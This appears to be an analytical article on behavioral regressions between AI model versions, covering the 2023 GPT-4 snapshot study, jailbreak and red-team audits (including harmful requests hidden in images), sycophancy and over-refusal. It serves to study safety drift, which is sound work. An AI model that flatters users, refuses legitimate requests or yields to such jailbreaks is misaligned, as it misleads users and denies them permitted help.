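# Behavioral Regressions Between Deployed Versions of AI Models, and What They Show About Where Safety Resides

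## What a model update changes, and the claim to be tested

A behavioral regression occurs when a newer version of an AI language model does worse than the older one on some property that the developer wanted. The newer version may flatter users whom it should correct, comply with a request that the older one declined, or decline one that the older one rightly answered. Companies update their chatbots every few weeks or months, often without changing the product name, so users can encounter a regression without knowing that anything is different. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. It also explained that it had withdrawn the April 2025 update within days because the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the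 expense of accuracy or their interests.

Cases like this one support the general claim that an AI system's safety is a property of one trained set of weights (the numbers inside the network) and that the developer must establish it again with each update. The claim is plausible, but it combines several ideas, and developers use "update" for anything from an edited sentence of instructions to a new network.

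### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The core of a chatbot is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how likely each possible continuation of a given input is. They do not change by themselves. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* points out that the models are static without human intervention.

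Training has two stages. In pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The result is close to a very powerful auto-complete tool and cannot yet converse. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI, its engineers first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on intended behavior.

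The relative weighting of these signals shapes the result. In simplified notation, the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

R(x, y) = λ₁r₁(x, y) + λ₂r₂(x, y) + … + λₙrₙ(x, y)

where each *r* is one signal and each λ is its share of the total. Safety has no compartment of its own here. A developer who adds a signal for user approval and leaves every other term alone has still reduced the relative influence of the safety and accuracy terms. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar point in Scientific American when he compared fine-tuning to gene editing: a change with one outcome in mind can have effects elsewhere.

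A deployed system has three more parts besides the weights. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before each conversation. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen what goes in or comes out. The serving software chooses which model answers, how long that model may reason first, which tools it can use, and how to convert an image into numbers. Users see only the combined result, so when a dangerous request gets no dangerous answer, they can't tell from the result alone whether the model declined, a classifier blocked the exchange, or the software routed the request to a more cautious model.

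### What counts as an update

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log, has examples at every level. In January 2026 the company edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. The same month it shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, lowered one setting by mistake, and restored that setting in February. During 2025 it began routing conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for software developers reports that in September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded two models' understanding of images, and advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. Going by these descriptions, none of the four changes required further training of the main model.

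Other updates replace the weights. The smallest change is switching to a variant with fewer parameters or a different quantization (storing each weight less precisely, to save memory). *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting modified models from outside, lists both as changes a provider may make without telling users. A new round of post-training changes more. OpenAI describes its mainline ChatGPT updates as post-training in which engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model. The largest change is a new base model, as with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which OpenAI presented as a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training.

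The product name is a poor guide to which of these happened. OpenAI moved the cutoff of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name. When it released another GPT-4o update in August 2024, it admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed. A new name can also be given to an existing model. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 with more time to think, and OpenAI referred readers to o3's safety documentation instead of writing a new set.

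Customers who want a model that doesn't change can ask for a snapshot, a dated version that keeps "performance and behavior" consistent, according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page. The name "chat-latest" instead points to a model that OpenAI regularly replaces. Without a snapshot, whoever built on the model has to handle the changes. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, described application developers repeatedly adapting to unannounced updates.

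### Drift and regression, capability and behavior

Drift is any measured change in behavior between versions, for better or worse. A regression is drift that makes a wanted property worse, so identifying one requires both a measurement and a judgment about what the developer wanted. For example, a version that declines more requests has drifted. The developer probably intended this if the additional refusals are for bomb-making requests, but if the model is declining more chemistry homework, it has regressed by over-refusing. An update meant to change one property can also affect another. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an o4-mini snapshot intended only to improve response length after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

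Behavioral changes are harder to measure in language models than in ordinary software. Programmers rerun old tests after each change and expect the same outputs. Ma and colleagues argued that this practice needs fundamental changes for language models because correctness means something different, results can change with small changes in the prompt's wording, and the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A difference between two versions is therefore evidence of drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version.

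Usage varies, too. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "model safety regression" for cases where an update to the parameters, add-on weights, reward models or even policy prompts weakens an attribute that an AI agent later relies on. This definition is reasonable for cataloging failures but less useful for finding out where safety resides, because it groups edited prompts with retrained networks.

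Capability is what a model can do, and behavior is what it does when asked. A model that could write working malware but has learned to decline has the capability without the behavior. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew this distinction in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in response to reports that GPT-4 had deteriorated during 2023. They argued that capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for the same model, while fine-tuning is cheap, is done regularly, and can elicit or suppress capabilities. Capabilities should therefore stay largely the same between updates while behavior varies a good deal.

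That expectation is now somewhat less reliable. OpenAI said its January 2025 update to GPT-4o improved results on academic tests of mathematics and science, so an update that keeps the model's name can improve its performance on hard tests, and perhaps its underlying capabilities. The distinction between what a model does and what it can do still matters for safety, because later training may bring out a dangerous capability that post-training suppressed but did not remove.

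### The claim in three parts

The statement that safety resides in the weights covers at least three propositions:

- (a) One particular set of weights produces the safe behavior.
- (b) The behavior does not pass to the next set of weights unless the developer trains it in again.
- (c) Each update therefore needs its own proof of safety.

Proposition (a) can be true to different degrees. If a model still declines a harmful request after someone removes the system prompt and the classifiers, the weights are producing the refusal. If it stops declining once the prompt is removed, the weights were at most part of the explanation.

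Most of the empirical disagreement is about proposition (b), whose meaning depends on where the new weights come from. If the developer continues training from the deployed version, the safe behavior is present at the start, and the question is whether further training erodes it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that even harmless training data can weaken safety, which suggests that the erosion is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". If the developer instead repeats post-training from a base model, as it must when the base is new, the old version's learned refusals are absent at the start. Any continuity then has to come through the training data and the reward signals, or through the base if the developer also addressed safety in pretraining. OpenAI's account of its ChatGPT updates fits this second case somewhat better, though it does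 not settle the matter.

There is also a possible exception to (b) that does not contradict (a). *SafeGene* (2026) packages safety-related weight changes as an adapter, a small add-on module, and reuses it across models of one family that were fine-tuned for different tasks. The paper reports fewer successful attacks and no loss of accuracy on those tasks. In that setting, safety is in the weights but can still be transferred between models, at least within the family.

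Claim (c) follows less firmly than its "therefore" suggests. Even if (b) is true, a developer with a sufficiently reliable training process might predict the result and check it only lightly. And (c) could hold even if (a) is false, because if safety depends on the whole arrangement, a change to any part of it requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, is closer to this broader reading. Its grounds for revising a model's safety report include material changes through further post-training, new tools, new integrations, or more computation at the time of answering. A product like o3-pro could qualify on the last ground without any change to its weights. But the code also lets developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, rather than start over.

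*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that black-box testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot guarantee that the model will remain aligned after an update. This is a reason to test again after each update, although the new test cannot guarantee that the model will remain aligned after the next one.

### Two rival views

One alternative view is that safety depends mainly on the layers around the model. *AI safety is not a model property*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Snake Oil in 2024, gives the best-known version of this argument, using phishing as its example. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the text has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Because the same output from the same model can be harmless in one setting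 and harmful in another, the defenses belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners, blocklists and account monitoring.

The argument is strong for misuse, the scope its authors chose. They expected it to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures, and they exempted material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual imagery of children. The argument applies much less to sycophancy, which involves no attacker and no downstream scanner. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context of use.

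OpenAI's own practice is close to that. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra as layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. For harmful actions that the model takes unprompted, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment of the model "the primary lever", with monitoring as an additional layer.

The outer layers also depend partly on the weights. Classifiers are trained networks with their own weights. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which use the main model's internal states as input instead of its text. A classifier fitted to one model's internal states may not work correctly on the next model's, so replacing the model may weaken a safeguard that appears to have stayed in place.

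The other possibility is that safety resides in the developer's training recipe and tests, which carry over when the weights do not. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes several ways behavior could persist across versions. Developers train new models partly on text that older models produced, and experiments suggest that such text can transmit dispositions even after filtering. Rewriting a behavioral specification means reopening an agreement among many teams. Training pipelines grow up around the specification, and customers build software that assumes certain refusals. The essay mostly warns that rules written for weak models may persist into strong ones, and it acknowledges that the size of these effects is uncertain. It also concedes that narrow, easily noticed behaviors are probably not hard to change. Refusing one type of request is a narrow behavior, so it may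 be among those this inertia protects least.

Tests carry over more straightforwardly. OpenAI tested Astra against the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that it had found in earlier testing periods. Such a test suite can catch a known failure if it returns, but it doesn't cover failures that nobody has yet thought to test for.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different predictions when only one thing changes. In the table, "layers" means the system prompt, the classifiers and the serving software.

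| Where safety rests | New weights, same layers | Same weights, new layers | Old weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Safe behavior may disappear unless the developer trained it in again | Little change | The old behavior returns |
| In the layers | Little change in harm to users | Safety rises or falls with the layers | Little change |
| In the recipe and tests | Little change if the recipe is the same and the tests are adequate; otherwise losses | Little change if the tests cover the new arrangement | The old behavior returns, but the fault recurs at the next update unless the developer corrects the recipe or tests |

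A successful rollback counts against the second view but does not help to choose between the other two, because the old weights also came from the old recipe. To separate those two views, one would train twice with the same recipe and see whether the safe behavior comes out the same. Commercial updates almost never provide that comparison, because the point of an update is usually to change the recipe, and the weights change with it. An outside observer also often cannot tell whether the layers stayed the same.

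## Comparing fixed snapshots: GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known outside measurement of how an update changes a chatbot. OpenAI had released two dated snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and two of its older model GPT-3.5. All four were available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software query a model, so the researchers could send the same prompts to the old and new versions. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.1, close to the minimum.

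Snapshots have dates in their names, so researchers know which version they are testing. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded answers from the live ChatGPT service over the same period and had to infer from sudden changes in the scores when OpenAI had updated the model. One such change was a fall in a reading-comprehension score from 58.07% to 48.20% between March and April. The drawback of snapshots is that they may behave differently from the ChatGPT product, where OpenAI can put other instructions and filters around the model.

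Chen and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks, each with a main score such as accuracy or the share of questions answered. They also computed the mismatch rate, the share of identical prompts on which the two versions gave different final answers. The table lists the main results with exact scores for all four snapshots.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
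|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

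### Refusals of sensitive questions

The safety test used 100 questions that the researchers judged a chatbot should not answer directly. They labeled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June. When they put each question inside a popular jailbreak prompt, the March version answered 78 and the June version 31. The June version answered fewer questions in both conditions, but it still answered more with the jailbreak than the March version had without it.

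Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 answered more of the plain questions in June (8) than in March (2). Under the jailbreak, it answered all 100 questions in March and 96 in June, so both versions had practically no defense against this prompt.

Even with only 100 questions, the evidence that GPT-4 tightened is solid, but the evidence that GPT-3.5 loosened is suggestive at best. To check how much could be luck, we can assume that random variation is equally likely to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. If the 8 questions that GPT-3.5 answered in June included the 2 it had answered in March, then six questions changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the two sets did not overlap, eight questions changed in one direction and two in the other, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. For GPT-4, the same calculation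 gives well under 1% whatever the overlap.

GPT-4's behavior changed more on opinion questions. Chen and colleagues asked the models to pick the single best option in 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the questions in both months.

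Whether that counts as a regression depends on what OpenAI wanted, since a company might well prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics. But users who ask the model to pick an option from a list and get a disclaimer have reason to call it over-refusal, and Chen and colleagues treated it as a failure to follow instructions.

The sensitive questions don't show how far the extra caution spread, because the correct response to all 100 was to decline. A model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The test would have needed a matching set of harmless questions that sound dangerous to separate better judgment from general reluctance. The opinion results hint that at least some of the change was general reluctance.

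The refusals also became less informative. GPT-4's average response to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters in March to about 140 in June. It had typically written a paragraph explaining why it would not help, but by June it apologized in one sentence. A user with a legitimate purpose would therefore learn less about how to rephrase the request.

### The dispute over prime numbers

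In the first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, posted in July 2023, the result that drew the most attention was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Rumors that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money were already circulating, and many readers took the paper as confirmation. But the software developer Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off. He complained that OpenAI published no release notes that would let anyone check.

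Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in AI as Normal Technology, found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same four snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that no model could succeed by looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime as well, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that none of the four versions was checking for divisors. The models listed the candidate divisors but guessed the answer without doing the divisions, and the update changed which way they guessed.

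Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, citing the critique and adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a smaller drop than before but still a large one. They also reported that the June version had a strong bias toward answering "composite".

The new figures are a weaker answer to the objection than they seem. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84.0% means that it got about 70% of the composites right. About 60% of the integers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, and only about 11% are prime, so about two thirds of the composites can be recognized from the last digit alone. A test-taker who called those numbers composite and all others prime would have scored about 84% on the revised test. This explains how the March version could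 do well on these composites and fail on the ones Narayanan and Kapoor chose, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit.

A second arithmetic task in the revised paper is better evidence that the models did some real calculation in March. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, and the right answer ranged from 0 to 4. GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March, too high to come from giving the same answer every time. In June it scored 35.2% and usually answered 1.

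In both tasks the prompt told the model to think step by step. On the happy-number task, the March version wrote out its steps, averaging 2,163.5 characters, while the June version averaged 10, enough for little more than the answer. Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 27.0% on happy numbers in March and 32.0% in June, so almost all of the March version's advantage came from writing out the steps. On primes without the instruction, the June version did somewhat worse (51.0% against 59.6%), but a coin flip would score 50%.

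This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, that the paper showed changed behavior but not lost capability. They reproduced the short answers themselves. The most direct check would have been to find another wording that made the June version write out its steps and see whether its accuracy recovered.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior matters less for safety than for mathematics. If GPT-4 can still do a calculation when someone finds the right prompt, little is permanently lost. But refusal is a behavior, so a model that stops declining dangerous questions has lost the property the developer wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behavior can do as much damage as a loss of capability to people who build products on a model.

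### Code, formatting and instructions

In the code test, a change of format looked like a loss of skill. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and asked for only the code. They submitted the unedited output to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's output passed on 26 problems in March and 5 in June. The June version had started putting its code inside the quotation marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the judge could not run the result.

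Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code was correct. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and reran the tests. The March version again solved 26 problems, but the June version now solved 35, so GPT-4's code had improved. Chen and colleagues still counted the extra text as a fault, reasonably, because the prompt had asked for code only. A company whose software runs the model's output directly would have seen most of its requests fail after the update, despite the better code, until an engineer found the cause.

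Chen and colleagues suspected that worse instruction following explained many of their results, so they tested it separately. In one test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% of the time in June. The June version still used the brackets but failed because it capitalized the first letter of the answer. In another test, GPT-4 had to avoid saying "sorry" or mentioning that it was an AI, and its compliance fell from 74% to 19%. They ran this test on their sensitive questions, though, so a version that refused more often, usually with an apology, would do worse even if it followed other instructions as well as before.

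Prompts that combine instructions provide cleaner evidence. The March and June versions performed about equally when asked only to add a comma to each word, only to capitalize letters, or only to remove quotation marks. When the prompt asked for both commas and no quotation marks, GPT-4's accuracy was 24 points lower in June.

One of the eight tasks is evidence against Chen and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. They connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, and had it search Wikipedia to answer questions that draw on several facts. LangChain accepts only replies in a fixed format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they examined, the March version had found the right answer but had not put it in the required format. A safer conclusion is that the June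 version followed different instructions. OpenAI had fine-tuned the June models to produce structured requests to other software, which *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes as a significant improvement. It is therefore not very surprising that one kind of formatting improved while others got worse.

### How an average hides regressions

GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June. But 12.2% of its answers changed between the two versions, almost three times as many as needed to account for that fall.

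These figures put limits on how many questions the update broke. Let N be the percentage of questions that went from right to wrong, P the percentage that went from wrong to right, and W the percentage on which one wrong answer replaced another. The fall in accuracy is the difference between losses and gains, and the mismatch rate is the sum of all the changes:

N − P = 86.6 − 82.4 = 4.2

N + P + W = 12.2

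Adding the two equations gives 2N + W = 16.4, so N = 8.2 − W/2. If every changed answer was right in one of the versions, W is zero, N is 8.2 and P is 4.0. At the other extreme, P is zero, W is 8.0 and N is 4.2. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions went from right to wrong.

Chen and colleagues inferred that the June version had corrected old errors as well as making new ones. The two figures don't strictly prove this, because P could be zero. But GPT-4 had been wrong on only 13.4% of questions in March, so if P were zero, more than half of those wrong answers would have had to change to different wrong answers, which is hard to believe. If a quarter of the wrong answers that changed became right, N would be 5.8 and P would be 1.6.

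The gap is larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell by 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed. By the same equations, anywhere from 0.8% to about 14% of questions could have gone from right to wrong. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that little had changed.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such losses negative flips, meaning items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. N is what the paper calls the negative flip rate, the share of all items that flip this way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of items that the old model got right, which gives between 4.8% and 9.5% for GPT-4 on the medical exam. Sheng and Lu studied models whose weights anyone can download and found negative flips even in updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to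 20 points. For example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

Regressions can also be concentrated where they do the most harm. Ma and colleagues tested five GPT-3.5 models, including the March and June snapshots, on labeling online comments as toxic or harmless. Across the updates they considered, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In one of their two datasets, discussions from the software site GitHub, 90% of those regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. A content filter built on such a model would have missed more abuse after an update than its overall accuracy suggested.

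Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times to measure the model's consistency, and 63.8% of the regressions involved inputs on which it had given the same answer every time. Checking only the inputs with inconsistent answers would therefore have missed most of the regressions. Whether the update improved accuracy also depended on the prompt. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% between the March and June snapshots with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

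The same reasoning applies to refusals. GPT-4 answered 5 sensitive questions in June, and in principle it could have declined all 5 in March. Even more refusals could have been lost under the jailbreak. The March version resisted on 22 questions, and the 31 that the June version answered could include all 22. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who depends on one particular refusal cannot assume from a lower overall answer rate that the model still refuses that question. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, so anyone can count the actual reversals.

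Some of these flips must be ordinary variation between runs, which Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 on the opinion questions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, compared with 27% between the versions, so most of that change was real. They gave no such figures for GPT-4 or for the medical exam. If two runs of the same GPT-4 version differed on 7% of exam questions, ordinary variation could account for more than half of the 12.2% mismatch between versions, and the range of 4.2% to 8.2% would include questions that the update had not affected.

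Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam-style questions, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points with the update, which hid regressions on individual questions. Among the questions on which a reliable change could be measured, 34% improved and 28% got worse. Comparing a single run of each version falsely flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed and missed 42% of those that had reliably changed.

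Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, regards the repeated GPT-3.5 runs as the closest published counterpart to his method, which starts by comparing a model with itself to see how much apparent drift is noise. He adds that none of the outside studies of deployed models he reviewed, including later audits, reports the smallest change it could have detected. That limit can no longer be measured for the GPT-4 comparison through ordinary access, because OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

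### The guess about a safety layer

Chen and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had probably deployed "a stronger safety layer" with the June version of GPT-4. They were guessing, because prompts and responses alone could not show whether OpenAI had added a separate filter or retrained the model's weights.

OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the June models for structured requests, so the weights did change. In a note of July 20, 2023, it listed refusals among the behaviors it was trying to improve in new versions, and conceded that some tasks might get worse even when most of its metrics improved. The stricter refusals were therefore probably intended, at least in part. But OpenAI did not explain in the note how it had changed them, or whether it had continued training from the March weights or gone back to the base model, so it is unclear whether any of the old refusals carried over.

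The study is good evidence that a model's behavior, including its refusals, need not persist from one version to the next. It is weak evidence that updates destroy safety, because GPT-4 became much stricter on the most direct safety test. That result fits the view that safety must be trained in again each time, since OpenAI could have done so more thoroughly in June. It also fits the view that safety resides in the developer's recipe and tests, since OpenAI was aiming at refusals and GPT-4's refusals improved on this measure.

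GPT-3.5 is the study's closest example of a loss of safety. OpenAI updated it on the same day as GPT-4, and it answered six more sensitive questions than before. OpenAI may have loosened the model's refusals on purpose, since a model that declines 98 of 100 sensitive questions may well decline many harmless ones. The change may also have been an accident of training. OpenAI said in December 2023 that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models with noticeably different refusal behavior. A difference of six questions is too small to show which explanation is right, or to rule out chance.

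## Outside audits of later releases

Later audits mostly compare successive models with different names, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, instead of two snapshots of one model. These updates often involve a new base model, so they are a harder test of whether safe behavior carries over. Newer models were safer than their predecessors in some audits and less safe in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as safety.

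### Fewer refusals and more harmful answers

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and later a successor to each. Twenty-six red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half of the prompts were text only, and the rest combined text with an image, for example by putting the harmful request inside a picture. Both generations received the same prompts through the developers' APIs. Human raters scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The two rounds of testing produced 82,256 ratings.

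The attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew any harmful content. The table gives this rate first for prompts with images, then for text-only prompts. The fourth column is the newer model's average rate across the two kinds of prompt, which were equally numerous, minus the older model's average. The last column is the overall change the paper reports.

| Older and newer model | Older: image / text | Newer: image / text | Change from these rates | Change as stated |
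|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 6.7% / 4.3% | 27.4% / 26.2% | +21 points | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 3% / under 3% | 19% / 20% | at least +16 points | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 72% / 63% | 50% / 60% | −12 points | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 36% / 32% | 35.4% / 33.5% | about 0 | −5% |

The last two columns should match but don't. The paper also states that attack success on text-only prompts fell by 4% between the GPT models, although its own rates for those prompts rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. Swapping the image and text labels in the first phase would not fix this. Attack success rises for GPT and Claude and falls for Pixtral in both sets of figures, so those directions are probably right. The sizes of the changes and the improvement in Qwen are doubtful.

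The panel of raters also changed, from 17 people to 12. The statistical analysis allowed for some raters being harsher than others, but if most of the second panel was new, the analysis could not fully separate harsher raters from more harmful models. Still, a harsher panel is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the scores of all four families. Pixtral and Qwen would have had to become much safer to get the scores they did.

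The newer GPT and Claude models also gave substantially fewer default refusals, in which the model declines entirely. A refusal always receives the best possible harmfulness score, so a newer model that answers a prompt its predecessor refused can at best match that score, however careful its answer is. Like the sensitive questions put to GPT-4 in 2023, the prompt set had no harmless requests that could show a benefit from refusing less.

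That doesn't explain away the increase, because the raters did find harmful content in the new answers. But the attack success rate counts any harmful content, apparently including answers the raters considered only mildly harmful, so GPT-5 could have a much higher rate than GPT-4o while rarely giving dangerous help. Ford and colleagues still ranked Claude as the safest family in both phases, and attributed its low scores more to frequent refusals than to inherently safer answers.

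Qwen Omni refused slightly more often than Qwen VL Plus, but its attack success rate was about the same. The extra refusals may have replaced answers that were already harmless.

### Counting the two errors separately

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, avoided this problem by measuring two error rates on different prompts. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it answers a toxic prompt with unsafe content. They collected 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models. Two of these models, a Llama model and a Qwen model, also labeled every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

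The two error rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.03). Some of the contrasts on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, were extreme:

| Model | Toxic prompts that drew unsafe content | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

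Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 refused fewer of the harmless prompts and complied with fewer of the harmful ones, but an auditor who looked only at refusals would have ranked Airavata far ahead of it.

The correlation is weaker evidence than these cases. Several models had harmful compliance close to zero, which leaves little variation for over-refusal to correlate with. The correlation also describes differences between models, so a developer who loosens one model's refusals may still find that over-refusal and harmful compliance change together. The result does establish that a change in refusals alone is poor evidence about a change in harmful compliance. This applies to both the fall in default refusals between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and the stricter GPT-4 of June 2023.

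The choice of judge also affects the results, since the two judging models agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. A refusal is usually easy to recognize, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a standard, and the two models seem to have applied different ones. An auditor who changes judges between releases could therefore report a safety regression when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

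### Stability within model families

Al Hasan and Biswas found that successive releases from the same company resembled one another more than they resembled another company's models. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 had harmful compliance below 0.12% and fairly high over-refusal. Qwen models from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5 had low over-refusal, and their harmful compliance fell slightly. This continuity would be unlikely if each update erased what the last model had learned about safety and the developer rebuilt it haphazardly.

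The statistical support for this is weak. Al Hasan and Biswas used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between families with the variation within them. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 7% of the time for over-refusal and 14% of the time for harmful compliance, so neither result meets the usual 5% threshold. The analysis included only six models, three from each family, and the millions of responses make each model's rate precise without adding more generations to compare.

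The conclusion also doesn't follow from the calculation. Even a significant result would have shown only that Llama differs from Qwen, and Llama could still change greatly from one release to the next. Over-refusal on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B, a relative increase of 30%. That increase is small compared with the range across all models on OR-Bench, from 0.26% to 40.70%, but a company whose product depends on the refused answers might still call it a regression.

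*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different picture of the same Llama models. The study asked 16 open-weight models to answer as a member of a demographic group, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and either rate how offensive or polite a text was or judge whether one sentence followed logically from another. These are all legitimate tasks, so every refusal was a false one. The study used 15 personas and nine wordings of the prompt, and sampled combinations at random because testing all of them would have been too expensive. Each model received between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task.

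| Older and newer model | Refused to rate offensiveness | Refused to rate politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5%, then 6.1% | 30.1%, then 0.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B | 17.3%, then 0% | 11.9%, then 0% |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.2%, then 13.2% | 0.03%, then 7.7% |

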